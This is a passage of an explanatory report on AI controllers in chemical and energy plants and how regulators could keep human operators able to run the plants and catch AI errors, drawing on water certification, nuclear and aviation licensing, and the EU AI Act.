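ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group as ENEOS Materials, uses a different AI at its Kawasaki refinery, developed with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. The AI has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, and ENEOS (2023) says it is more economical and efficient than manual operation. It uses 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves at once, according to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*. In January 2024 the companies put AI in control of a crude oil distillation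 unit, a much more central part of the refinery, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reported that the AI there adjusts 13 valves. If it stopped, operators could have many more decisions to make than the crew at Yokkaichi, unless conventional controllers took back some of the valves.

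One aim of the AI at Kawasaki is to make the plant depend less on technicians' varying skill. When the AI stops, those differences in skill matter again, and managers may have had no reason to measure them while it was running.

In METI's casebook, ENEOS says it hopes to use the time that automation saves for inspecting equipment, which could also add to operators' knowledge of the plant. ENEOS also expects AI to let a small crew keep a plant running during an epidemic. A small crew would have the most trouble if the AI failed, so an owner planning this should test the fallback with a crew that size.

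None of these companies reports how well its operators perform without the AI. ENEOS compares the AI with manual operation, but only to show how much better the AI is. Repeating this comparison each year would show whether manual operation was getting worse.

### A power company's worry

The power station projects in METI's casebook use AI for inspection rather than control. Kansai Electric, a Japanese power company, put cameras, microphones and other sensors in a thermal power station and used AI to check their data for anything abnormal. It hoped to halve the time staff spent on inspection rounds.

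Kansai Electric says that efficiency and quality have improved overall at its power stations. But it still relies on veterans' know-how to deal with accidents, and it fears that technical ability will decline as routine work becomes automatic. It has therefore started adding notes on the finer points of a job to its new manuals, alongside the steps. The concern deserves some weight because a company has little reason to invent a drawback of its own project, but Kansai Electric hasn't measured a decline. The notes may preserve the reasons for a step, but they probably won't preserve knowledge such as how a failing pump sounds.

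The casebook describes only ten projects, none of them at a waterworks or a nuclear plant. We can't learn from it how many such plants have AI in closed-loop control, or how their operators are doing.

### What the agencies recommend

The AI at Yokkaichi had been running for nearly four years when CISA and its partner agencies published their guidance on industrial AI on 3 December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The table compares some of the agencies' advice with what Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials have reported.

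| The agencies' advice | Reported practice at Yokkaichi |
|---|---|
| Test the AI away from the live plant first | Simulator trials, then checks against past and live data |
| Limit AI's active control without a human in the loop | Operators approved settings for six months, then the AI set the valves itself |
| Be able to return to conventional automation or manual control | Operators can switch the AI off; no test reported |
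| Set thresholds for returning to control without AI | Rules limit the AI's actions; no threshold for switching it off reported |
| Maintain staff's ability to operate the plant | No manual practice or test reported |

ENEOS Materials did not break any rule here. The guidance is voluntary, no Japanese agency signed it, and "limit" doesn't mean "forbid". The agencies might accept an exception for a column with two valves under AI control, fixed limits and working interlocks. The gaps in the last three rows are easier to criticise, because an owner could fill them without giving up closed-loop control.

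CISA and ASD's ACSC also argue that keeping people involved in decisions keeps them trained for an emergency, which is only partly convincing. If the controller at Yokkaichi had stayed in advisory mode, operators would have had up to 96 recommendations a day to approve, and they might soon have stopped thinking about most of them. Those who kept thinking would have maintained their knowledge of the column, but not necessarily their ability to choose a setting themselves. A few hours of manual control each month would probably maintain that ability better than approving thousands of recommendations.

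The agencies don't say how much practice operators need or how well they should perform without the AI. An owner could offer a short course on AI and claim to have followed the advice on skills. The agencies' advice on contracts is more specific. They want owners to control when AI features are switched on or off, and vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI could act inappropriately. If operators at Yokkaichi had been unsure whether a strange valve movement was normal, such a notice could have helped them decide.

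### Whether interlocks are enough

A defender of these plants could argue that worry about operators is misplaced because interlocks keep the plants safe. An interlock acts within seconds at any hour, and it works without sustained attention or an understanding of the AI. A staff member at Yokkaichi cited the plant's safety instrumentation as a reason for having had "no worries at all". Yokogawa counts it as a safety gain that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to control the valves around the clock, since people make mistakes when they do so.

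Much of this is right, especially where a process can become dangerous within a minute. Some manual work is also not worth preserving just to keep people in practice. At one of JFE Steel's coke works, wireless sensors were expected to reduce the temperature measurements taken by hand in a hot and dangerous area from 20,000 to 1,000 a month, according to METI's casebook.

But interlocks are also imperfect, and how often they have to act depends partly on the operators. Suppose a column has one upset a year that would reach an interlock if nobody intervened, and the interlock fails one time in 100. If operators catch nine upsets out of ten, the interlock has to act once in ten years and fails to stop an upset about once in 1,000 years. If the operators lose that ability, it fails to stop one about once in 100 years. An AI that prevented nine upsets out of ten would bring that back to once in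 1,000 years. These numbers are invented, but a plant's owner could replace them with real ones by counting how often the interlocks acted before and after the AI was installed. The companies haven't published those counts.

Interlocks also leave the operator with work to do. When one shuts down a column, someone has to find out why and then manage a start-up, the stage at which the fatal accident at Texas City happened. Interlocks do nothing about a problem that stays within the limits, such as a slowly fouling condenser or a product drifting out of specification. They protect only against the hazards their designers thought of, and they rely on sensors that may be faulty.

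The nine agencies write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the protection that depends on safety systems working correctly. That responsibility can lie with the engineers who design and test the interlocks as well as with the operator watching the screen. An owner who wants to rely on interlocks should therefore calculate the risk assuming that the operator catches nothing. If that risk is acceptable, the loss of manual skill will mainly reduce production and make restarts harder. If it isn't, the owner is relying on operators to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and has to test whether they can.

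## Surveys and records of lapsed certificates and digital knowledge

Operators' certificates may not show whether they could run a plant without its automation, although an owner may check them first because they are already on file. Suppose a waterworks has three operators. Ruth's certificate expired in March because she missed a renewal course, but she still adjusts the chlorine dose on every shift. Dale's certificate is valid, but he moved to a planning job six years ago and hasn't controlled the plant since. Carl has a valid certificate and works every week, but he qualified on dials and handwheels that the owner has since replaced with a distributed control system.

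Research on skill decay suggests that Ruth, the weakest of the three on paper, would dose the water by hand better than Dale, because recent practice seems to matter more than total experience. Dale might remember the chemistry but forget the order of steps in a start-up. The ranking would also depend on the fault. Carl could do best if the screens went blank and the old handwheels still worked, and worst if the screens stayed on but showed a tank level that had stopped updating. These are guesses from studies of other people, since nobody seems to have given all three kinds of operator the same test.

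### What a water certificate covers

The United States had about 52,000 drinking water utilities and 16,000 wastewater utilities in 2016, according to *Water and Wastewater Workforce* (2018) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most serve fewer than 10,000 people, and a rural utility may have a single operator. States certify the operators, and each state sets its own standards for those who treat wastewater. For drinking water operators, Congress required minimum standards in 1996, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued them three years later, according to WaterWorld's *EPA Publishes Final Guidelines for Operator Certification* (1999). A state without a suitable certification programme loses a fifth of its annual money from a federal water fund.

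Candidates typically answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as chemistry, disinfection, hydraulics and arithmetic, according to the American Water Works Association. They also need experience, which the Environmental Finance Center Network lists as six months for a very small system and four years, including two in direct charge, for the highest class.

*Evaluating the State’s Water Systems and Wastewater Treatment Operator Certification Program (Limited-Scope)* (2025), by the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit, reports that candidates passed 1,260 of the 2,573 written exams they took from 2022 to 2024, or 49 per cent. Passing requires a score of 70 per cent. These figures count attempts rather than people, and one person took the same exam six times. State officials blamed poor preparation for the failures. They also said that passing shows an operator has the knowledge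 the job needs, but the auditors did not check this by watching anyone run a plant.

In *Operators*, part of Kentucky's training material, LeFevre makes a more modest claim, telling utilities that a certified person has met the knowledge requirements for understanding the basics of treatment. This doesn't mean the person can run a plant alone or knows how to run every kind of plant.

Carl's certificate would probably survive the change to digital control. Kansas has five classes of certificate for different types and sizes of plant, and a new control system doesn't change a plant's size. In Kentucky, the person in charge needs a valid certificate in the plant's class or a higher one, according to the Kentucky Rural Water Association's *Compliance with Operator Requirements*. The exams also change slowly. Kansas officials told the auditors that they follow EPA guidance and that substantial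 changes to the drinking water exams could put federal grants at risk. Their 2021 review of those exams updated the language.

### Which lapses an inspector finds

Operators usually keep a certificate by taking courses. In Oregon, someone who runs a small water system takes a free course every three years and sends in a new application. Oregon Drinking Water Services explains that operators need to pass the exam only once, provided they don't let the certificate expire. An operator who passed in 2008 and never missed a course may therefore have gone 18 years without a test. Operators who forget to renew have to pass the exam again, which gives better recent evidence of what they know than the courses do.

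States enforce the rules on expired certificates. In California, penalties for offences that include working with an expired certificate range from $100 a day to $5,000 per violation, according to CalMutuals, an association of water companies. State inspections of drinking water utilities cover eight areas, including whether operators meet the certification requirements. An inspector who checked expiration dates would flag Ruth but not Dale or Carl. EPA's guidance also tells inspectors to consider whether a utility has enough qualified staff, so a thorough inspector might ask when Dale last worked a shift.

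Enforcement records are therefore a poor measure of how many plants have operators who couldn't cope without automation. Ruth's missed course counts the same as a plant where nobody has ever qualified, and people who have a valid certificate but no recent practice aren't counted at all. A utility can also comply without gaining much. An EPA official told GAO that when a utility loses its certified operator, the state may help it find one nearby to work part-time. That operator may be excellent but might have to learn the plant's peculiarities during an upset.

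### How grid operators renew

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) certifies the operators who balance supply and demand and direct the flow of power on the high-voltage grid. It runs one programme for the whole grid, whereas water operators often can't transfer a certificate from one state to another. Grid operators pass an exam, then renew their certificates every three years with continuing-education hours, which must include some simulations.

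The simulations improve on a water course taught entirely from slides because operators can practise decisions in them. Dale would probably gain more from rehearsing a blackout than from a lecture on reliability standards. But a record of hours shows only that someone took part, and an employer would still need to know how well they did. A common exam also cannot cover the particular software in every control centre, so a grid operator whose employer installs a new system may hold a valid credential and still be in Carl's position.

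### Requalifying at Palisades

Palisades, a nuclear power station in Michigan, shut down in 2022 and began decommissioning. Its owner, Holtec, then decided to restart it. No American nuclear plant had restarted after beginning decommissioning, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades gets a key green light from NRC* (2025). Much like Dale, the former operators knew their plant well but could no longer practise on a running reactor.

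Holtec says that 26 former Palisades licensed operators completed requalification in 2024. We can't tell from this count how many started or what they scored. We also can't tell whether their old licences stayed in force while the plant was shut or the regulator had to issue new ones.

Since October 2023, a training team with over 50 senior trainers has given staff at the Palisades nuclear plant more than 178,000 hours of instruction, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC clears way for Palisades restart*. Inspectors from the regulator, the NRC, checked the plant's simulator early in 2024 and had no findings (NRC, *Palisades Nuclear Plant simulator inspection report*, 2024). The training programme also gained accreditation, and the trainers said they were enrolling staff in further requalification training (World Nuclear News, *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*).

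The public results are more informative about new applicants than about returning operators. In June 2025, 12 people at Palisades took their first licence exam, which included a written paper, practical tasks and simulated events. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025) reports that ten passed every part and two failed the written paper, for which the pass mark was 80 per cent. The NRC licensed one of the ten immediately and delayed the other nine licences until it had more information.

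The examiners also listed weaknesses that several applicants shared. One was that reactor operators relied too much on senior operators to know the procedures for abnormal events and emergencies. This habit would matter in a real emergency, as deference to one colleague did at Marshall. It would have been harder to spot in the written exam.

One written question described a sudden loss of steam and asked which feedwater valves the automation would leave open if the operators did nothing. The examiners' answer was that one valve would close and the other would stay open. The plant's training staff objected that the pressure in the reactor building, 3.8 pounds per square inch, was already within the range of 3.7 to 4.3 in which a second automatic signal might close both. The NRC accepted both answers. An applicant had raised the point about the range, which suggests that the applicant understood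 the equipment better than the original answer required.

On 24 July 2025, the NRC announced the main approvals for the restart (NRC, 2025), and Holtec said licensed operators could go on shift. The company later reported a "fully staffed team of licensed Operators". But the reactor still had no fuel in June 2026, according to an NRC letter. Unless the returning operators had worked at another plant, they had not run a reactor for about four years. Nuclear News has since reported that fuel loading has begun. In July 2026, the NRC approved another group of applicants for examination (NRC, *Operator Licensing Examination Approval*, 2026).

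Palisades shows that an owner can bring operators back after a long closure if it has a simulator, a large training budget and years to prepare. Few waterworks have any of these. We can't yet tell how well the operators kept their skills without scores from their first simulator attempts, before retraining began. The owner of the next plant to reopen could record those scores at little extra cost.

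### A retirement wave that stays ahead

When an experienced operator retires, the certificate is easier to replace than the unwritten knowledge. American officials have warned about retirements in the water industry for years. Michigan Public's *Retirements by water and wastewater plant operators are leading to workforce shortages* (2024) reports that an EPA official said 30 to 50 per cent of the workforce would be eligible to retire within five to ten years. His figure came from a Brookings Institution report published six years earlier.

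The same range had already appeared in a 2010 industry report. GAO traced the range to a small 2008 survey in which utilities chose whether to take part. According to that survey, nearly a third of utility executives and a quarter of operators would be eligible to retire by 2013. The figure for operators is below the bottom of the range.

A figure of 30 per cent would not be alarming anyway, because if a workforce is spread evenly over 35-year careers, 10/35, or 29 per cent, will retire in any ten-year period. Government forecasters expected 2.8 per cent of water operators to leave the labour force each year between 2016 and 2026, compared with 4.7 per cent of all workers. Including those who move to other occupations, the figures were 8.2 and 10.9 per cent.

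Some regions may be worse off. The National League of Cities' *Building a Resilient Water Workforce in U.S. Cities* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 20 per cent of water utility workers in New England may retire or change roles each year. In ACTAT's *West Virginia Water Workforce Survey*, launched in 2023, about 92 per cent of respondents were 35 or older. The anonymous online survey received 146 responses, 84 of them from operators. Because 35 is well below retirement age, the result is better evidence that few young people are joining than that many older workers are about to leave.

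Vacancies affect oversight more directly. In 2017, six large utilities told GAO that between 2 and 15 per cent of their operator jobs were vacant. Of the 11 utilities it interviewed, six were using more overtime because they had trouble replacing workers. Small utilities often couldn't find certified operators, so they hired beginners and trained them. GAO chose the 11 partly because they had shown signs of hiring trouble, so the figures don't represent utilities nationwide.

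The forecasters also expected the number of water operators to fall slightly because of automation. A utility that automates may therefore find it easier to fill its shifts but have fewer people who could run the plant by hand. Training could make up for some of this, but the National League of Cities cites AWWA research in which fewer than 60 per cent of utilities said their training programmes were fully funded.

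### What operators know about digital control

Published tests of what water operators know about digital control or AI are hard to find. Researchers have more often asked utilities about their equipment and plans. For *A Performance Audit of Drinking Water Cybersecurity* (2026), the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General sent a survey to 507 contacts at community water systems. Of these, 117 (23 per cent) answered the question about what they monitored or controlled digitally. Among those who answered, 91 per cent named tank levels, 86 per cent pumps, 55 per cent valves and 44 per cent the equipment that adds chemicals.

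Fewer than a third of respondents had a plan for responding to a cyberattack, and a third of those plans did not explain how to run the system manually. So at most

*1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9*

or about 22 per cent had a plan that covered manual operation. Around half of those with any plan had not practised it or didn't know whether they had. Some utilities may keep instructions for manual operation in another document, which would make this figure too low. On the other hand, the utilities that did not reply may be less prepared than those that did.

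In June 2023, an attack forced a Utah town to run its water system manually for about three weeks. Customers still received water, but recovery cost about $360,000, including overtime. The staff evidently had enough skill to keep the system going. We don't know whether certified operators did most of the work or whether a town with newer staff would have managed as well.

The survey questions were about what organisations do. One was "Do you regularly provide cybersecurity briefings to your governing council or board?", and 56 per cent of 116 respondents said no. Someone could answer yes without knowing how to tell a steady tank level from a frozen reading. The auditors also had outside specialists check five systems, and found that at least three needed to improve in areas such as login security and network layout. This was a useful check on the survey, but it tested the equipment rather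 than the operators.

Utah's environment department responded that it would work with legislators to require plans for manual operation, first for systems serving at least 3,300 people. It will also consider whether operators should study cybersecurity to renew their certificates. This could help Carl if somebody tests what he learns. CyberScoop's opinion article *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* omits a "not" in one sentence, which turns the official advice into the claim that "large language models should be used to make safety decisions", although it quotes the advice correctly a little later. An operator could read the article for an hour's credit and come away with either version, and without a test, the certificate would not show which.

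Asking operators how confident they are would not show whether they can spot a fault. Suppose 80 out of 100 operators say they could spot a frozen level reading, but only 50 spot one in a simulator. At least 30 of the confident operators would have failed. These numbers are invented, but a utility could get real ones in an afternoon by asking the question first and then running the test. The test should include operators like Carl, whose long experience may make them overconfident about the new equipment. If the utility uses AI, the test should also include a wrong recommendation from it.

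### Whether certification prevents violations

EPA's *About Operator Certification* calls certification an important step in promoting compliance with drinking water law. This is plausible, because someone who doesn't know how much chlorine to add can easily break the law, but the evidence is weak. In 2018, GAO found that neither the EPA nor the industry's national associations had analysed whether utilities with unmet staffing needs had more violations. All 11 utilities in GAO's sample had broken the law at least once in ten years. Their managers said that hiring difficulties were not the cause, but the violation records were not detailed enough for GAO to check this.

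Violations are also a poor measure of how well operators control a plant. A utility can commit one by adding too little disinfectant or by sending in a report late. Better monitoring may reveal more violations without the water getting worse. A poor town may also struggle both to pay a certified operator and to replace a worn-out pump, so differences in town wealth could explain a link between certification and clean water.

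*Knowledge Spillovers and Safe Drinking Water Act Compliance* (Redican, 2022) says most research on violations has looked at utilities and ignored operators. Redican surveyed operators in Michigan about how often they talked to operators elsewhere. More contact was associated with fewer violations in rural districts but more in urban ones. Rural operators may learn from each other, especially if they work alone. Operators may also call colleagues because their plant is in trouble, which could explain the urban result. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it measured contact between operators rather than certification.

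Kansas could use existing records to better test whether its exam predicts how well operators work. The state has the exam scores, and the EPA collects records of violations. Researchers could compare plants whose operators barely passed with plants whose operators scored 90 per cent or more, allowing for each town's size, income and water source, and counting only violations that an operator could have prevented by controlling the plant differently. If high scorers had no fewer of these violations, the exam would be a poor guide even to ordinary work, and the state would have little reason to trust it to predict how operators perform when the automation fails.

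## Nuclear and aviation licensing as a model for AI supervision

American regulators require reactor operators and airline pilots to have done the job recently and to keep passing tests, so a certificate earned years ago isn't enough. A regulator could license the supervisors of AI controllers in the same way. Someone like Dale, who has a valid water certificate but has spent six years in a planning job, would then have to practise before taking charge of a plant again.

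### What the rules require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually. eCFR's *Licenses*, part of the online edition of America's federal regulations, gives the conditions as of August 2026. Gan and Gan summarise the recency rule for airline pilots.

| | US reactor operator | US airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the last 90 days |
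| If the person falls short | 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague, with a full plant tour and shift handovers | May not serve |
| Tests | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | Must be trained, tested and proficient in the aircraft |
| Equipment covered | One plant, and only the controls named in the licence | Recent landings must be in the same type of aircraft |

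Dale would lose his active status after one quarter away, but the minimum for keeping it is only five 12-hour shifts a quarter. That is 240 hours a year, or 12 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year.

Reactor operators also have to practise particular events. Each year they start up and shut down the reactor, control the feedwater by hand, and deal with leaks and losses of power, using a simulator for anything they don't do in the plant. Every two years they deal with further problems, including a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the chain reaction. The owner can replace this list with a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while someone else works the controls, so they may get less practice than they are credited with.

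### An audit of manual flying

Three landings in 90 days are weak evidence that a pilot can fly the other parts of a flight by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for 90 per cent of flight time, according to ETSC's *US government report highlights risks of increasing use of automation* (2016). In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually.

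Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing how well they flew manually or monitored the automation. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, according to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*.

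Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) reports that the auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines. They were examining the FAA, so their findings show that it lacked data on manual flying, not that pilots flew badly. The audit is ten years old, and the FAA may know more now. Even so, the audit is a warning to anyone who wants to copy the recency rule, because a regulator could confirm that every pilot had made three landings and still not know whether pilots were getting enough manual practice.

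A plant owner could collect this information more easily, because the plant's distributed control system can record when someone switches a loop to manual and how long it stays there. If each operator logs in separately, the owner can add up each person's hours of manual control.

The pilots whose skills weakened under automation and the Polish doctors who found fewer growths when working without AI all belonged to licensed professions. Licensing evidently didn't prevent the decline. But neither study compared them with unlicensed people doing the same work, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without licensing.

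### Reactors designed to be safe without an operator

The NRC has begun to relax its rules for reactors that depend less on people. Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It doesn't set a minimum number of shifts that operators must work to stay in practice. Instead, eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires the owner to propose its own way of keeping them in practice, for the NRC to approve. The owner must also examine every operator at least once every 24 months. Anyone who fails comes off duty until they retrain and pass another examination.

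Some Part 53 plants don't need individually licensed operators. To qualify under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the owner must show that the plant would stay within its safety limits in an accident even if nobody acted, and that no credible human mistake could disable the protections. Operators there hold a general licence, which covers anyone in the job who meets the conditions. They must still understand the plant's readings, evaluate an emergency and be able to shut the reactor down, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*.

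The owner chooses the form, pass mark and frequency of generally licensed operators' examinations, subject to the NRC's approval. Anyone who fails is taken off duty, as with individually licensed operators. These rules are in the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*.

The NRC has proposed going further for microreactors, which are much smaller than ordinary power reactors. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 May, would let owners run them remotely or let them run autonomously (NRC, *Proposed Part 57*). Operators with a general licence would no longer need a separate operating test every year, and owners wouldn't need a full-scope simulator. The NRC accepts that "very long periods may elapse" before anyone has to control some of these reactors by hand. The final rule is expected on 26 January 2027, according to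 Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The proposal also lets these operators depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency, because the NRC cannot predict every situation a reactor might face. An operator who has gone years without practice at the controls could therefore have to improvise in an event nobody foresaw.

The NRC's main defence is that these reactors can do less harm. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's office for advanced reactors, compared their risk with that of research and test reactors. Under existing rules, operators of non-power reactors need to work only four hours a quarter.

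Neither the nuclear nor the aviation rules relax their requirements because a controller is highly capable. Part 53 relaxes them only if the plant's physical characteristics and protective equipment keep it safe without human help. To get similar treatment, a chemical plant's owner would have to show that people would be safe if the AI controller made a serious mistake and the operator did nothing, and four years of good results from the AI would not show this.

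### Hours on shift and hours of control

An operator can work every required shift without controlling the process. In 60 hours beside an AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi, an operator would see about 240 rounds of valve settings and might choose none of them, but those hours would still be recorded as regular practice.

This is a good objection to a rule that only counts shifts, but the nuclear rules also require manual exercises and an annual test. Someone who had only watched could keep an active status but might fail the test. Operators also learn things on shift that they can't learn in a simulator, such as which pump is out for repair, what the last shift changed and whom they can ask for help.

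The pilots' rule improves on a shift count in one respect, because it counts something the pilot has done. A regulator could ask someone supervising an AI to control the column by hand for a number of hours each quarter and complete a simulated start-up. That would be better evidence of practice, but it wouldn't show how well the supervisor performed.

### Controllers that change after the test

A reactor operator's licence covers one plant, and the test simulator must behave like that plant. This works because operators can learn about new equipment before they use it. An AI controller can change its behaviour without a visible change to the plant. Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether a new version took over at Yokkaichi in April 2022. If a vendor updated its controller every month, an annual test would cover only one of the year's 12 versions.

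However, retraining the AI doesn't change how the column responds to a valve, so an operator who could control the column by hand before an update can still do so afterwards. Only the part of the test about recognising the AI's mistakes may need repeating.

Matching the simulator to the AI should also be easier than matching it to a worn pump, because the owner can run a copy of the same software. Simulating the column is still the difficult part. Part 53 requires owners to keep testing their simulators and to correct any differences promptly, or explain why they don't matter. The older rules also require operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

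An owner would need to decide which updates require a new test. One way is to feed a year of recorded readings to the old and new versions and compare their choices. A decision every 15 minutes would give 35,040 comparisons. The owner might, for example, require a short retest if the two versions' valve settings differed by more than five percentage points in over 1 per cent of comparisons, or about 350.

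Engineers can't tell from recorded readings how the column would have responded to the new version's settings, and an ordinary year may not include the upset in which the versions differ most, so they would also have to compare the versions in simulated upsets. If the vendor issued updates faster than operators could learn them, the owner could keep the old version until the next test.

### Faults the examiner has thought of

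Examiners at nuclear plants draw their operating tests partly from the plant's safety report, its procedures and reports of past events, according to CustomsMobile's *Operating tests*. Most of the faults in these tests are therefore already known. An AI controller may fail in a new way, and an operator who has passed every test may not recognise the failure.

Operators can often respond safely to a fault before they know its cause. At Texas City, comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have shown that the tower was filling, whatever was wrong with the level gauge. An examiner can test whether operators make such checks by using a fault they haven't practised. The fault can already be known to others, but the examiner has to keep the test cases secret.

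Learned controllers are also a new source of faults for examiners to use in tests. Engineers can run a copy of the controller through thousands of simulated upsets, with drifting sensors and unusual feeds, and keep the cases in which it does worst. Some of these will be mistakes that nobody would have thought to write into an examination. The search would miss any failure that the simulator can't reproduce.

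Some failures would be impossible for any operator to detect. If the AI and every display rely on the same false reading, the operator has no evidence that anything is wrong. An examiner who finds such a case should report it to the owner as a missing instrument and exclude it from the operator's score.

### Industries without a licence

Much of the chemical industry has no individual operator licence that a regulator could extend to AI supervision. As Vogel and colleagues pointed out, it also has no common standard for refresher training like those in aviation and shipping. At Texas City, a technician certified the operator after testing him verbally. A national licence would need examiners, simulators and pass marks for thousands of processes, and an examination for a butadiene column would show little about whether someone can run a chlorine plant.

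Under the general licence in Part 53, the newest set of nuclear rules, the owner writes the training and examination programme, the NRC approves it, and an NRC representative can attend the examination. A chemical regulator could attach similar conditions to a plant's permit without creating a new profession.

It wouldn't have to start with every plant either. The NRC's distinction between plants that need human action to stay safe and plants that don't would work for chemical plants too. An owner whose safety calculation relies on operators catching a fault would have to test whether they do. An owner who could show that interlocks and other protections were enough on their own would have lighter duties.

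An owner who writes the examination may make it too easy, especially if failures would leave shifts unfilled. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bears only part of the harm from missed faults also keeps less skill in reserve. The regulator should therefore set the minimum pass mark and choose some of the cases itself.

### What one person's licence leaves out

Licensing the operator at Texas City wouldn't have given him a second person to help run three units, or a rest after 29 consecutive shifts. At Marshall, Enbridge tested its pipeline operators but not the analysts whose explanations the operators accepted. The vendor of an AI controller also affects supervision, because operators may be unable to spot a misreading if the vendor's screen doesn't show which sensors the AI used.

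Nuclear licensing looks better on this point when one looks beyond the operator's licence. Under the proposed Part 57, an owner would have to support its staffing plan with studies of the work people do. The plan would become part of the plant's operating licence, so the owner would need the NRC's permission to cut the crew below the approved level. Control rooms would have to show specified safety information and let an operator shut the reactor down immediately.

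A regulator that copied only the operator's examination would leave most of this out. It would also be easier to blame a licensed individual for an accident caused by too few staff or a bad display. The licence should therefore come with duties for the owner, including keeping a minimum crew and giving operators written authority to stop the AI.

None of this compels an AI vendor to tell an operator how its controller behaves. European law does more because it places separate duties on the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it.

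### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, these systems include safety components used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. Chemical plants are not on this list, so an AI running a butadiene column would count as high-risk only under another part of the Act.

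Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Depending on the system, this may include limits that the AI can't override and a way for the operator to make it respond. The Act still allows fully automated operation. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as the owner of a gas network, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

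These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for critical infrastructure on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other European safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

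Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to check their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. Suppose the gas network appoints an engineer who has controlled it by hand for ten years. Six years later, she still has her training record and her authority but hasn't controlled the network by hand since her appointment. Neither article sets a number of practice hours or requires a test of whether she still could.

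"Necessary competence" can sensibly be read as current competence, and it would be hard to defend an owner who appointed someone unable to do the job. But an inspector would still need evidence, and without a required test, that evidence may be a course certificate. A course on automation bias may not help much either, since training hasn't prevented the bias in experiments.

Technical standards cover some of the details. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, an international document on how an AI system transfers control and how to verify that people can control it. Another, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, covers using conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. An owner could use the first to check that control passes to the operator when the AI stops, but would still need to find out what the operator does next.

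### A test with the AI off and the AI wrong

A regulator could require such a test without licensing anyone. For example, the owner of a distillation column with an AI controller could test every operator on a simulator every six months. The test would have two parts, one with the AI off and one with the AI running but sometimes wrong.

In the first part, the AI switches off with little warning and leaves the valves where they were. The operator then controls the column for two hours, using the usual written procedures. At some point the supply of waste heat drops. To pass, the operator must keep the liquid level within 10 per cent of its target for at least 108 of the 120 minutes, without tripping an interlock. The AI at Yokkaichi keeps the level within 5 per cent, but the operator's limit is wider because a fallback has to be safe, not as efficient as the AI. An owner should replace the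 10 per cent with a limit based on how quickly its own column becomes dangerous.

In the second part, the AI stays on and the operator sees 20 cases of 15 minutes each. In ten, the AI does something harmful, perhaps because a sensor has frozen. In the other ten, it acts correctly, although some of its actions look strange. The operator doesn't know how many cases are of each kind. To pass, the operator must correct the AI in at least eight of the harmful cases, early enough for the correction to work, and may override it in no more than two of the others. Without the second limit, an operator could pass by switching the AI off every time.

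If the cases are independent and equally difficult, the chance of passing the second part is

*P(at least 8 of 10 faults caught) × P(at most 2 of 10 correct actions overridden)*

For an operator who catches 90 per cent of faults and overrides 10 per cent of correct actions, this is 0.930 × 0.930, or 0.865. The table gives the results for other operators.

| Faults caught | Correct actions overridden | Passes first time | Passes within two attempts |
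|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 86% | 98% |
| 75% | 10% | 49% | 74% |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 29% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100% (always overrides) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The test separates good operators from poor ones fairly well, but a single result near the pass mark is weak evidence of an operator's ability. A stricter mark wouldn't necessarily help. If operators had to catch all ten faults, about two-thirds of those who normally catch 90 per cent would fail. Unlimited attempts would help poor operators pass, because someone who normally catches only 60 per cent would have about an even chance of passing at least once in four tries. Anyone who fails should retrain before retaking the test with new cases.

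The consequence of failing can follow Part 53. An operator who fails either part of the test stops supervising the AI until they have retrained and passed, but can keep working in the control room beside a colleague who has passed both parts.

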